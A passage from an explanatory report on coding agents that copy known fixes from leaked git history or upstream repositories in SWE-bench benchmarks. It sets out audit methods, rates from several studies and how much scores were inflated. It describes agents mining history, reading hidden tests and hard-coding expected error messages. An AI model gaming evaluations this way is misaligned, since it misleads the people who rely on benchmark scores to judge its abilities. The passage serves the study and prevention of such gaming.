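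For that review, three language models voted on each run. Each received the agent's patch, the gold patch, the suspicious commands and an index of the trajectory, and answered "hack", "clean" or "unclear". A model can connect a command to its output and then to the final patch, which a pattern search can't do. The three judges agreed on 93% of verdicts. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when judges always agree, was 0.746. The judges could still agree on a wrong verdict, because models that follow the same written rules can make the same mistake.

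The paper's worked example is a passing run on django-14122, presented as a confirmed case in which the hack could have affected the score, yet the paper also puts the rate of such cases at zero. In that run the agent made the same code change as the gold patch but kept the old comments, so comparing the two patches alone would not have shown copying.

The 31 confirmed runs are 1.2% of the total, although the paper gives 2.5% and 3.07% elsewhere. All three figures cover every kind of reward hacking. The most common kind was weakening a test that the grader then overwrites, so the rate of history mining was lower.

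People can weigh context better than a script can, but few teams can read thousands of long trajectories, so they usually check only the runs that a model has flagged. This removes false alarms but doesn't find the cases the model missed. It can also lower the count considerably. The Meerkat audit first reported 17 traces but confirmed only 6.

In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) compared human verdicts with those of a three-model panel on runs by Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Overall, the people and the panel agreed 87.8% of the time on whether the agent had attempted a shortcut and 82.3% of the time on whether the attempt had succeeded. Agreement was highest, at 95% and 93%, under the standard prompt with network access, where shortcuts were most common.

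When the prompt told the agent to find its own solution, agreement fell to between 77% and 89%. In that setting the panel flagged attempts in about 14% of Qwen's runs, so the share of disputed verdicts was about as large as the share of flagged runs. Low rates from a model judge therefore deserve more caution than high ones.

### Past or future

According to *FrogNano*, the most common false alarm is a commit that looks like the future fix but is from the project's past. The paper's instructions to the judges include several tests for telling the two apart, but each can give the wrong answer, sometimes in ways the paper does not mention.

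| What the reviewer sees | *FrogNano*'s reading | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The commit's date is earlier than the base commit's | Past; the strongest single sign | A fix written early and merged late also has an early date |
| `git show <commit>^:<file>`, which prints a file as it was one commit earlier | Past; the agent is recovering code from before a fault | If the commit is D in the earlier drawing, the one before it is C, which contains the fix |
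| The commit appears in plain `git log` | Past; a guaranteed ancestor | The agent may already have moved HEAD to a later commit |
| The agent compares two releases no newer than the base version | Past; the agent is tracing a regression | A maintenance release of an old version can be newer than its number suggests |
| The commit message cites a lower issue number than the task's | Weak evidence of past | The two numbers may come from different trackers |
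| The commit cites the task's issue, changes the same files as the gold patch and has a later date | Future; a leak | The test misses D, which concerns something else but still contains the repaired code |

Issue numbers are especially misleading in Django tasks. The number in a task's name, such as django-14311, is a GitHub pull request number. Django's commit messages cite tickets in Trac, a separate bug tracker whose numbers run higher. A commit that mentions ticket 32314 looks newer than pull request 14311 but may be years older.

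The date test needs the base commit's date, which the judge doesn't always have. In the django-14122 example, the input lists the base commit as unavailable. An auditor who still has the container can avoid most of these problems by running `git merge-base --is-ancestor`, which checks whether one commit is in another's history.

Other false alarms involve nothing hidden. Agents run `git diff` and `git stash` to review or set aside their own edits, and `git show HEAD:<file>` prints the version that the agent started with. An agent may download a data file or clone a small example project because the bug report links to it. Lines from the gold patch may also already be in the repository when the developers' fix moved existing code, or when the agent copied a pattern from a neighbouring file.

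In the bluemonday case, Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, searched the log for issue #56 and copied the change it found. This case is harder to judge because the history did contain the answer, and Le and colleagues had deliberately left the project's full history in place. In its final message, the agent described the change as "the fix pattern used before". The patch passed both the test for the security flaw and the developers' own test.

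The issue number and the agent's description both suggest a past commit. But Le and colleagues don't give the commit's date or its position relative to the base commit, and a later fix for the regression could also have cited #56. If the commit was an ancestor, the run would be acceptable under the *FrogNano* rules, but Le and colleagues count it as a leak.

### The first counts

A member of the SWE-bench team gave the first estimate, saying the loophole had affected a tiny fraction of agents in a tiny fraction of their runs. The team had described only a quick preliminary search and did not give the number of agents, runs or confirmed cases.

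The estimate may well have been right for all the agents on the leaderboard taken together. But averaging over every agent submitted since 2023 would hide a high rate among the newest models, the only ones the team thought were affected.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published firmer numbers in late 2025. It used a language model to search the logs of its own past evaluations, and people checked each success the tool reported. The SWE-bench Verified logs covered one run on each of 498 tasks by five models: OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, Anthropic's Opus 4, and DeepSeek's R1-0528. The agents had internet access to install software.

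To solve two tasks, o3 read and used a newer version of the library's code. Its methods included downloading code from GitHub and installing the package's latest release to read the source. In one run it wrote that it would fetch the developers' changes for "a lesson". Both cases are upstream lookup, which makes o3's rate 0.4%. In an overview of the audit, Hamin and Edelman give 0.1% as a lower bound for SWE-bench Verified. That matches two cases in roughly 2,490 runs across all five models, so the 0.1% figure averages o3 with four models that had no such cases.

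CAISI also looked for history mining and found cases where Opus 4 viewed future commits, but none where it viewed the developers' fix for the issue it was working on. In one run, Opus 4 searched the log for a string of digits connected with the issue's tests and found an April 2019 commit that changed tests for formatting small decimal numbers, the subject of the bug.

CAISI does not say how many runs included such views. *FrogNano* counts reading the hidden tests in a future commit as reward hacking, even if the agent never uses them. If the commit that Opus 4 opened contained the tests used for grading, the run would count as a case in *FrogNano*'s audit but not in CAISI's.

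These results don't conflict with the pytest run in issue 465. The agent there was Claude 4 Sonnet, which CAISI does not list for this benchmark. CAISI also warns that its tool may have missed cases.

### Datacurve's review of SWE-Bench Pro

The startup Datacurve reported much higher rates in May 2026, when it released its own coding benchmark, DeepSWE, and a review of SWE-Bench Pro. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on every task. A language model then reviewed the results, which covered about 90 runs per model on each benchmark.

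The judge marked a run "CHEATED" when the agent had passed by reading the answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, it marked more than 12% of runs this way for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The agents used commands such as `git log --all` to find the merged fix and pasted it into their own patches. These runs made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. The judge found no such runs by GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, and the rate for Google's Gemini models was around 1%.

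The sample is small, with only 90 runs per model, so 12% is about 11 runs and 1% is a single run. A model with a true rate of 3% would still produce no cases in 90 independent runs about 6% of the time. The runs were also not fully independent, because each model attempted the same 30 tasks three times. Still, chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between the Claude and GPT models, which was about 11 runs versus none.

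Datacurve had a commercial interest in the result, because its review found fault with the benchmark that DeepSWE was meant to improve on. VentureBeat notes this interest and adds that a model reached the verdicts without human reviewers. *When the Ruler Is Wrong, No Measurement Matters* (2026), a blog post about the release, says that nobody had independently calibrated the model's judgments. Both accounts credit Datacurve with publishing its data and trajectories, so others can examine the flagged runs. The blog post also reports that Poolside, a company that develops coding models, reproduced the finding and recorded it as issue 93 in SWE-Bench Pro's GitHub repository.

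Two other sources also found agents doing this on SWE-Bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety published trajectories in which agents took fixes from the git history or the network, but it gave no rate. Jain's audit at Cursor, which used a different judge, found history mining in 9% of the runs by the newer Opus 4.8 Max and upstream lookup in 57%. Cursor also sells a coding model, but Jain reported that this model was affected too.

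### Attempts after the fix is gone

Removing future commits from a benchmark's containers should stop agents from finding the fix in the repository's history, but they may keep trying. Ludwig and colleagues tested three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual in such containers, with three runs per model on each of the 300 tasks. When the models had the standard prompt and network access, judges found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempted shortcuts in 60.7% of its runs and was helped by them in 43.8%. The corresponding figures were 84.7% and 71.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash, and 90.1% and 79.2% for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

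These figures combine four routes, so none of them is a rate of history mining alone: upstream lookup, the local git history, memory, and other sources such as files elsewhere on the disk. With the network off as well, the judges still found successful shortcuts in 23.9% to 34.0% of runs. Most of these probably involved memory, since neither the history nor the network could supply a fix. The judges' rules allow a model to think about code it remembers from the original project, but count writing that code as a shortcut. Gui treats any use of memory as honest work, so the same run could be a shortcut in one study and a clean solution in the other.

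The team repeated the experiment on DeepSWE. Datacurve wrote this benchmark's reference solutions itself and never merged them into the original projects, so there was no developers' fix to find. With the network on, the judges still recorded attempts to find one in 55.5% to 89.1% of runs. Agents evidently look for existing fixes without knowing whether one exists.

The success rates on DeepSWE are harder to interpret. With the network off, they were zero for GLM and Qwen but 24% for DeepSeek, on tasks whose solutions should not have been available anywhere. DeepSeek may have written code from memory that was related to the solution, or the judges may have counted too much as help. The three judges were the same models as the three agents under test. A majority vote prevents any model from deciding the verdict on its own runs alone, but it can't correct an error that all three share.

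Gui also found that nearly every model tried to find the fix in the history of his cleaned repositories, but his results do not give a rate per run. He reports which search patterns appeared for each model on each task across three runs, so a model that searched in one run looks the same as one that searched in all three. He also chose difficult tasks and does not rank the models.

*Laguna M.1*, Poolside's report on its own coding model, covers runs on SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro with patched containers. A model judge and a manual review found no significant reward hacking in these runs. Poolside doesn't give a count there or say what it would have considered significant.

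### Comparing the rates

The table lists the results that have both a rate and a clear denominator. The percentages from Ludwig and colleagues are for the standard prompt with network access.

| Source | Model | Benchmark | Denominator | Rate and what it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | o3 | SWE-bench Verified | 498 runs | 0.4% solved through upstream lookup |
| CAISI | Opus 4 | SWE-bench Verified | 498 runs | 0% viewed the developers' fix in the history |
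| Datacurve, via VentureBeat | Opus 4.6 | SWE-Bench Pro | About 90 runs | Over 12% passed by history mining (25% of passes) |
| Datacurve, via VentureBeat | Opus 4.7 | SWE-Bench Pro | About 90 runs | Over 12% passed by history mining (18% of passes) |
| Datacurve, via VentureBeat | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | About 90 runs each | 0% passed by history mining |
| Jain | Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-Bench Pro | 731 runs | 9% history mining; 57% upstream lookup |
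| *FrogNano* | FrogNano | SWE-bench Verified | 2,499 runs | 1.2% reward hacking of any kind, including failed attempts |
| Ludwig and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench Multilingual, cleaned | 900 runs | 60.7% attempted any shortcut; 43.8% succeeded |
| Ludwig and colleagues | GLM-5.3-Flash | SWE-bench Multilingual, cleaned | 900 runs | 84.7% attempted any shortcut; 71.2% succeeded |
| Ludwig and colleagues | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | SWE-bench Multilingual, cleaned | 900 runs | 90.1% attempted any shortcut; 79.2% succeeded |

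The figures in the last column measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the models by how readily they take a known fix. Qwen's 90.1% covers all four routes and includes attempts that found nothing, while Datacurve's figure for Opus 4.7 covers only passes that came from the git history.

Even within one study, the comparison between models can depend on whether copied fixes are measured as a share of runs or of passes. In Datacurve's review, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had similar rates per run, but copied fixes made up a larger share of Opus 4.6's passes, probably because it passed fewer tasks.

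An agent's access also affects where it looks for the fix. An agent that finds the merged pull request on GitHub doesn't need to search the local history. Opus 4.8 Max's 9% figure for history mining might have been higher without a network connection, so it isn't evidence that the model was more restrained than Opus 4.7.

The prompt can matter more than all of these factors. When Ludwig and colleagues added an instruction to solve the task independently, Qwen's attempt rate on Multilingual fell from 90.1% to 13.8%, though the tasks, tools and network access stayed the same. With that instruction, the gap between Qwen and DeepSeek shrank from about 30 percentage points to almost zero.

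Comparisons within a single study are safer, because the models faced the same tasks and the same judge. Datacurve's results indicate that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 mined repository history on SWE-Bench Pro far more often than GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. They don't show that OpenAI's models generally avoid known fixes. OpenAI's o3 was the only model in CAISI's audit that solved tasks by reading newer code.

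## How much the leak raised benchmark scores

Copying a fix raises an agent's score only on tasks the agent would otherwise have failed. Agents also copy fixes for tasks they would have solved anyway, so copying raises scores by less than the share of runs with a copied fix, sometimes much less.

### From copied fixes to extra points

Two quantities determine the effect. Let *r* be the share of all tasks that an agent passes with a retrieved fix, and let *q* be the chance that it would have solved those same tasks without one. Then:

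```
inflation = r × (1 − q)
```

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and passes ten of them by copying. If it could have solved six of those on its own, *r* is 10%, *q* is 60%, and the leak added four points to its score. The inflation can't exceed *r*, and it equals *r* only if the agent would have failed all the copied tasks on its own. In CAISI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 passed 0.4% of its tasks by reading newer code, so it gained at most 0.4 points.

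An agent may copy on unusually hard or easy tasks, so *q* can differ from its overall resolve rate. Gui's models tended to turn to the history after an attempt to solve the task without it had stalled. An agent that does this copies mostly on tasks it finds difficult, so *q* is low and each copied fix inflates the score more. If an agent looks for an existing fix at the start of every task, *q* should be close to its usual resolve rate. Tasks that the model can solve from memory also count towards *q*, so a score with the inflation from copying removed may still include training-time leakage.

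Auditors can estimate *r* by reading trajectories, but they can't tell from these what the agent would have done without the fix. Researchers therefore run the same model in the original containers and in cleaned ones, and treat the difference in score as the inflation. If they also know *r*, they can calculate *q* as 1 − inflation/*r*. This assumes that removing future commits affects only the tasks on which the agent would have copied the fix. That is roughly true, although an agent may waste steps searching a cleaned repository, and scores vary from one run to the next.

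### The IQuest-Coder correction

IQuestLab, the AI research division of the Chinese hedge fund Ubiquant, released the IQuest-Coder-V1 family of coding models on 1 January 2026. According to AiCybr's review *IQuest-Coder-V1* (2026), the initial score on SWE-bench Verified was 81.4%. IQuestLab had used outdated Docker images, which let the model reach future commits in the `.git` folder. It then repeated the evaluation in the official SWE-bench environment and corrected the score to 76.2%.

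The correction lowered the model's rank among the other companies' models compared in the *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The original score of 81.4% would have put it ahead of all of them, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9%. The corrected score of 76.2% puts it level with Gemini 3 Pro and just behind GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Outsiders could trace the problem because IQuestLab had published the trajectories. On Hacker News, a programmers' forum, one commenter wrote that the developers would have caught it immediately if they had looked at a single output. A member of the SWE-bench team added that the benchmark's code no longer had the problem and asked people to use the latest version.

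The 5.2-point correction amounts to 26 of the 500 tasks. One figure reported for the original run is that 24.4% of its trajectories, or 122, used `git log`. It remains unclear whether this counts every trajectory in which the agent ran the command or only those in which it copied a fix. The first reading is more literal, and plain `git log` is a routine command. The formula shows what different numbers of copied fixes would imply:

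| Tasks passed with a copied fix | *r* | *q* needed for a 5.2-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| 122 | 24.4% | 79% |
| 60 | 12.0% | 57% |
| 26 | 5.2% | 0% |

The size of the correction alone doesn't show whether the model copied mainly on tasks it would otherwise have failed, because that also depends on how many fixes it copied. If all 122 trajectories contained a copied fix and passed, the model would have solved 79% of those tasks anyway. That is close to its corrected score, as one would expect from an agent that copied on easy and hard tasks alike. If fewer than 52 contained a copied fix, the model would have failed most of those tasks without it. Even at the highest count, about three in four of all trajectories contained no copied fix, so a developer who checked only one would probably have missed the problem.

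### SWE-Bench Pro with and without future commits

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, a study from Amazon Web Services (AWS), tested 17 models on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks in both original and cleaned containers. The containers had identical working files. Agents had no internet access in either, so looking up the fix online can't explain any difference in scores. In its main experiments, AWS ran each model five times on the full benchmark.

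AWS also searched the trajectories from the original containers for passing runs in which the agent ran `git show` on the commit that contained the gold patch. The last column of the table gives these runs as a share of all tasks.

| Model | Drop in points | Original | Cleaned | Passed after opening the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 6.87 | 57.45% | 50.58% | 4.67% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.66 | 53.67% | 50.01% | 4.32% |
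| GPT-5.4 | 3.32 | 59.90% | 56.58% | 5.33% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1.12 | 58.57% | 57.45% | 0.00% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.88 | 54.58% | 53.70% | 0.65% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.55 | 46.37% | 45.82% | 1.09% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05 | 50.15% | 50.10% | 0.90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.50 | 54.00% | 54.50% | 0.21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.61 | 49.43% | 50.04% | 0.00% |

Four more models, including Grok 4.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, lost between 0.16 and 0.57 points and never opened the fix in this way. Sonnet 4 is the model whose pytest run appeared in issue 465.

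Only the first three drops in the table are clearly larger than chance variation. Six of the 13 models never opened the fix in a passing run, yet their scores still changed by between +0.61 and −1.12 points. A change of about a point is therefore little evidence that the leak had raised a model's score.

AWS's repeated runs allow a second check, an estimate of how much the scores vary by chance. If a model solves a given task with probability *p*, at least one of two attempts succeeds with probability 2*p* − *p*². The gain from the second attempt is *p*(1 − *p*), which is also the variance of a single attempt. Opus 4.6 averages 57.45% with one attempt and 63.10% with two, so the average variance is 0.0565. Over 731 tasks and five runs, this gives a standard error of about 0.4 points for one score and 0.6 points for the difference between two, which is less than a tenth of the 6.87-point drop.

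The same method suggests that IQuest-Coder's 5.2-point correction was more than chance variation between runs. In AWS's runs, Qwen3.6 27B scored almost the same as IQuest-Coder on SWE-bench Verified. If IQuest-Coder's score varied as much as Qwen's, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, a quarter of the correction.

After the containers were cleaned, two newer models also no longer scored higher than their predecessors. Opus 4.6 had beaten Opus 4.5 by almost three points in the original containers but was three points behind in the cleaned ones. Sonnet 4.6's lead of 3.5 points over Sonnet 4.5 disappeared.

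### Why the drop can exceed the retrieval rate

Opus 4.6 passed 4.67% of tasks after opening the fix, but this is a lower bound on *r*, so its larger loss of 6.87 points doesn't necessarily break the rule that inflation can't exceed *r*. AWS counted only one command, `git show`, with one identifier. It would not have counted an agent that read the same change through `git log -p`, compared its files with a later branch, or opened a merge commit or later release with the repaired code.

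If the drop is accurate, Opus 4.6 must have passed at least 6.87% of tasks with retrieved material, and AWS missed about a third or more of those cases in its count. Datacurve's figure for the same model and benchmark is consistent with this, at over 12% of runs. If *r* is 12%, the AWS drop implies that *q* is about 43%, a little below the model's cleaned score of 50.58%. This is more a plausibility check than an estimate, because Datacurve used only 30 tasks and a different set-up.

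For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the drop is smaller than the share of tasks passed after opening the fix, so each model must have been able to solve some of those tasks without help. GPT-5.4 opened the fix and passed on 5.33% of tasks but lost only 3.32 points, so *q* is at least 38%. The same calculation gives at least 15% for Sonnet 4.6. These lower bounds are rough, because a one-point error in either model's drop would change that model's bound considerably.

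GPT-5.4 opened the fix more often than any other model in AWS's 13-model comparison, but Datacurve had found no history mining by this model in about 90 runs on the same benchmark. So the contrast Datacurve found between the Claude and GPT models does not hold in every harness.

### A prompt that sends agents into the history

For four models from Alibaba's Qwen family, AWS added a third condition that kept the original containers but told the agent to inspect the git history. The agent had to run `git log -p` and `git blame` on each file before editing it, and search for each symbol named in the task with `git log --all -S`.

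| Model | Original | Original, with history instructions | Cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75% | 64.51% | 43.39% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 51.40% | 66.81% | 49.68% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 47.44% | 55.51% | 47.68% |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 46.70% | 48.91% | 45.22% |

The `--all` in the instructions brings every branch and tag into the search. The instructions do not mention future commits or existing fixes, and a senior developer might give a new colleague similar advice. With the leak, Qwen3.6 27B scored less than two points above its cleaned result under the normal prompt. With the instructions, the difference was 17.13 points.

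Some of that rise may be legitimate, because the agent also read past commits that could help it understand the code. AWS gives no score for the same instructions in cleaned containers, which would separate the two effects. It attributes 23.14 percentage points of the model's score to the leak, more than the 17.13-point difference, presumably because the model could have solved some of the tasks without the leak. If so, *q* was about 26%.

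Qwen3-Coder Next benefited from the leak even without the instructions. Under the normal prompt, its score fell 14.36 points when the future commits were removed, twice as much as Opus 4.6's. The study's summary reports inflation of up to 6.9%, which leaves out this larger result.

Alibaba had published a score of 44.3% for Qwen3-Coder Next on SWE-Bench Pro, and AWS's harness appeared to improve on it by more than 13 points. Without the leak, the harness scored 43.39%, about the same as Alibaba's result. A team that tested a new harness only in the original containers could easily have credited the harness's design with points that came from the leak.

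### The drop on SWE-bench Multilingual

Zheng and colleagues made the same comparison on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, whose containers still had future commits because the maintainers' cleaning code covered only Python projects. They tested eight models before and after removing the commits, using the same harness throughout, a general-purpose agent program called OpenClaw. They blocked network access except for the connection to the model, and the prompt also forbade using the network.

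Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, or 24 tasks, after the cleaning. Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 points, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. None of the eight models scored higher.

Zheng and colleagues ran each model only once in each condition, so chance affects their results more than the AWS study's. If single attempts varied as much as Opus 4.6's did on SWE-Bench Pro, the standard error of each difference would be about two points. The drop for Opus 4.7 is four times that and almost certainly real. Kimi's drop is probably real, but Qwen's could easily be noise. None of the eight models improved when the commits were removed, and the chance of that would be under 1% if removing them made no difference to any model.

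By the formula, an 8.0-point drop means that Opus 4.7 passed at least 8% of the tasks with the help of future commits, allowing for noise. Zheng and colleagues do not report a retrieval rate, so *q* can't be calculated.

### With the internet open as well

AWS and Zheng et al. cut off network access for these comparisons, so agents couldn't look up the upstream fix online. For Cursor's study, Jain let agents use the internet and the repository's history, then blocked access to both and compared the scores.

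The audit of Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-Bench Pro found upstream lookup in 57% of the runs and history mining in 9%. The auditing agent did not see whether a run had passed. Of the successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix. In one case, the coding agent found a web page that displayed the benchmark's gold patch and hidden tests. In another, it obtained the hidden test files and hard-coded the error message they checked for.

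Jain then built a stricter harness. It deleted the `.git` directory before the agent started, created a new repository with a single commit, and restored the original history only for grading. It also blocked internet access, except through a proxy that let the agent install packages from approved registries. The table shows the main results.

| Benchmark | Model | Standard | Strict | Drop in points |
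|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Opus 4.6 | Not given | Not given | Under 1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 Max | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 Max | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8 Max passed 87.1% of tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, and 63% of those passes used a retrieved fix, so *r* is about 55%. A 14.1-point drop then gives an estimated *q* of about 74%, meaning the model would have solved roughly three-quarters of the tasks on which it looked up the fix even if it hadn't looked it up.

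That is almost the same as its strict score of 73.0%, so the tasks on which it copied were about as hard for it as the rest. A model that looked for fixes only when it was stuck should have a much lower *q*. Opus 4.8 Max seems to have looked for them routinely, at least in this harness.

The 57% and 9% probably overlap. If no run had used both routes, 66% of runs would have retrieved the fix. Only 55% both retrieved it and passed, so the other 11% would have failed despite having the developers' solution. They would make up most of the 12.9% of runs that failed, which is hard to believe.

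The 14.1 points can't be divided between the two routes, local history and GitHub, either. History mining occurred in 9% of the runs, so it could have added at most nine points, and with a *q* of 74% it would have added between two and three. But an agent that can't use one route may switch to the other. Closing one route at a time would show how often agents switch, but it wouldn't give two separate effects that add up to the total.

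The strict harness also removes more than a cleaned container does. It removes the project's past commits as well as its future ones, so agents can't use `git blame` or read old commit messages, and they can't look up documentation online. Some of the drop may come from losing this legitimate help. Opus 4.6's tiny drop suggests that the loss has little effect, though scores might fall further for a model that relied more on these tools. The drop could also understate the leak's effect, because the package registries remain open and could offer a newer release of the project that contains the fix.

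Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a competing coding agent and prefers to evaluate models on its own private benchmark, which looks better if the public ones are unreliable. But Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro. On Multilingual, it fell from ninth of the 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting that Jain lists in the standard harness to last in the strict one. Jain writes that Cursor doesn't treat Composer's standard score on SWE-Bench Pro as reliable.

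The fuller Multilingual results also show larger drops when models reason for longer, though the trend is uneven. Opus 4.8 lost 3.8 to 5.2 points at its three lower reasoning settings, and 8.2 and 9.1 at the two highest. GPT-5.5 lost 1.1 points at its medium setting and 3.4 at its highest. Models that reason for longer usually take more steps, which gives them more chances to come across a fix or to think of looking for one.

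Opus 4.7 lost between 1.6 and 5.1 points in these runs, depending on the setting. Zheng and colleagues had measured a drop of 8.0 points for the same model on the same benchmark, when it had only the history to draw on. Closing two routes should lower the score at least as much as closing one, if everything else is equal. Noise in the single runs may explain part of the difference, and the harnesses and prompts also differed.

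### Two results for Opus 4.6

The studies' results conflict most clearly for Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro. AWS measured a drop of 6.87 points when it removed the future commits. Jain measured a drop of less than one point, even after removing the entire history and internet access.

The difference between the two results is unlikely to be due to chance. Jain doesn't state the number of runs, but even with a single run in each harness, the results would be about four standard errors apart.

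Jain's standard harness left the network open, so Opus 4.6 might have looked up fixes on GitHub instead of searching the repository's history. The strict harness blocked both routes, and the model's score dropped only slightly, so neither route had added much.

Cursor's containers could have held fewer future commits than AWS's. Jain's audit found Opus 4.8 Max copying fixes from the history on this benchmark, so at least some of Cursor's containers leaked fixes. The original images may have differed in which branches and tags they kept, which could have made fixes easier to find in AWS's runs. The difference would have to be large to hide almost the whole effect.

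Reasoning effort is also an unlikely explanation. AWS ran Opus 4.6 at its maximum setting. Jain doesn't give the setting for the SWE-Bench Pro result, but on Multilingual the model lost less than a point at both the high and maximum settings.

The remaining possible explanations are the prompt and the harness, which other experiments show can have an effect this large. AWS's instructions about the repository history increased the difference for Qwen3.6 27B from two points to 17. In the study by Ludwig and colleagues, telling another Qwen model to solve the task independently eliminated most of its attempts to find the fix. Jain also warns that the size of the drops depends on the prompts.

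AWS's prompt for Opus 4.6 suggested starting by exploring the repository and encouraged long reasoning, but didn't mention git. The agent worked mainly through a command shell, where `git log` is an obvious way to explore. Jain doesn't give the wording of Cursor's prompt, so it's unclear which difference mattered.

Whatever the cause, Opus 4.6 probably copied fixes far less often in Cursor's runs than in Datacurve's review. At the rate in that review, its score would have dropped by less than one point only if *q* were above 92%, but the model solved only about half of all tasks in AWS's cleaned containers. Auditing Cursor's Opus 4.6 trajectories the same way as those of Opus 4.8 Max would test this directly.

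The disagreement also affects Jain's main conclusion, that reward hacking is far more common with newer models. Opus 4.6 is the older model in that comparison, and its small drop makes the rise to Opus 4.8 look steep. AWS found a similar increase one version earlier, from 0.88 points for Opus 4.5 to 6.87 for Opus 4.6, although it ran Opus 4.5 at a lower effort setting. Both studies support an upward trend among the Claude models, but starting at different versions. The evidence on GPT models is mixed. GPT-5.4 lost more than GPT-5.2 in AWS's runs, but Jain found no similar increase, and GPT-5.5 lost slightly less than GPT-5.4 at the same settings on Multilingual.

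Correcting a published score by subtracting the drop that another team measured would therefore be a mistake. For example, subtracting AWS's 6.87 points from Cursor's standard score for Opus 4.6 would give a result about six points below the model's score in Cursor's strict harness.

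## What benchmark maintainers changed

SWE-bench's maintainers corrected their build code soon after issue 465, but the correction only helped people who rebuilt their images or downloaded new ones. SWE-Bench Pro had the same fault, but its revised version took much longer to appear. Even after the repository is cleaned, an agent that can't find the fix there may look for it elsewhere.

### New images for SWE-bench

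According to Jain, pull request 471 in the SWE-bench repository removed future git history from the images, and pull request 533 added further git cleanup in early 2026. Zheng and colleagues had found that the images for non-Python projects had not been cleaned, and it is unclear whether the later change covered them.

Neither change affected scores already on the leaderboard. Regrading the old patches in new images would not have helped, because a copied fix passes the tests in any image. Correcting an entry requires rerunning the agent or reading its trajectories. SWE-bench hosts the trajectories for leaderboard submissions, and according to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, outsiders used them to assess how the loophole had affected the results. It is unclear whether the team then re-scored or removed any entries.

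The new images also didn't update the copies evaluators had already downloaded, which they have good reason to keep. LogicStar's *How We Made SWE-Bench 50x Smaller* (2025) puts the 500 images for SWE-bench Verified at 240 GiB. Downloading them all can take 30 hours because free downloads are limited. Cursor's images predated the repair, as Jain acknowledges, and IQuestLab's inflated score in January 2026 also came from outdated images.

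Third parties also distribute copies of the images. LogicStar compressed the whole set into a 5 GiB archive that anyone can download. Such an archive keeps whatever the source images contained when it was made, so users still need to check the repositories inside.

Epoch AI removes all repository history after the original issue when it starts a container, according to its page on SWE-bench Verified. This method works with Docker images of any age, and Epoch AI built its own images from SWE-bench v2.1.0. Docker writes a container's changes to a temporary layer and leaves the image unchanged, so the cleanup has to run again for every attempt at a task.

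Epoch AI describes the cut-off as the original issue but doesn't specify whether its code compares dates or ancestry. A fix is almost always newer than the issue it resolves, so a date filter set at the issue would catch fixes dated before the base commit, which a filter set at the base commit misses. However, the base commit can also be newer than the issue, and a strict date filter would then remove some of its legitimate history.

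### SWE-Bench Pro, from the first report to V2

In 2025, a GitHub user reported the leak in SWE-Bench Pro in issue 7, "Repo state leakage", in the benchmark's repository.

In February 2026, OpenAI nevertheless recommended Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, partly because models had memorised less of Pro. OpenAI had tested memorisation on Verified by having GPT-5 question other models about each task for up to 15 turns, to see how much of the fix they could recall. This kind of test can't detect a fix stored in the container. OpenAI therefore steered developers away from a benchmark with newly cleaned images and towards one with a publicly reported leak.

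Issue 93, "Git reward hacking in SWE-Bench Pro OSS", reported the problem again in 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, removed SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026 for a different reason. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, for example because the hidden tests check for details that the task description omits.

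Meanwhile, some users had repaired the benchmark themselves. The Center for AI Safety published a patched version for Harbor, a framework for running agents in containers, and warned that the official Harbor images might still leak. AWS, Cursor and Poolside also ran Pro in containers they had cleaned or patched. Two results labelled "SWE-Bench Pro" in mid-2026 could therefore come from containers that exposed very different material to the agent.

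The revised benchmark came out in October 2026, at least nine months after issue 7. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from Scale AI and the model developer Reflection AI reviewed all 731 public tasks. They discarded 89 and repaired 391, which left 642 tasks. Most repairs fixed incomplete task descriptions and faulty grading code. To stop agents from retrieving fixes, the team also scrubbed the git history, blocked network access while the agent works, and moved the final grading to a clean container.

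### Three ways to clean a repository

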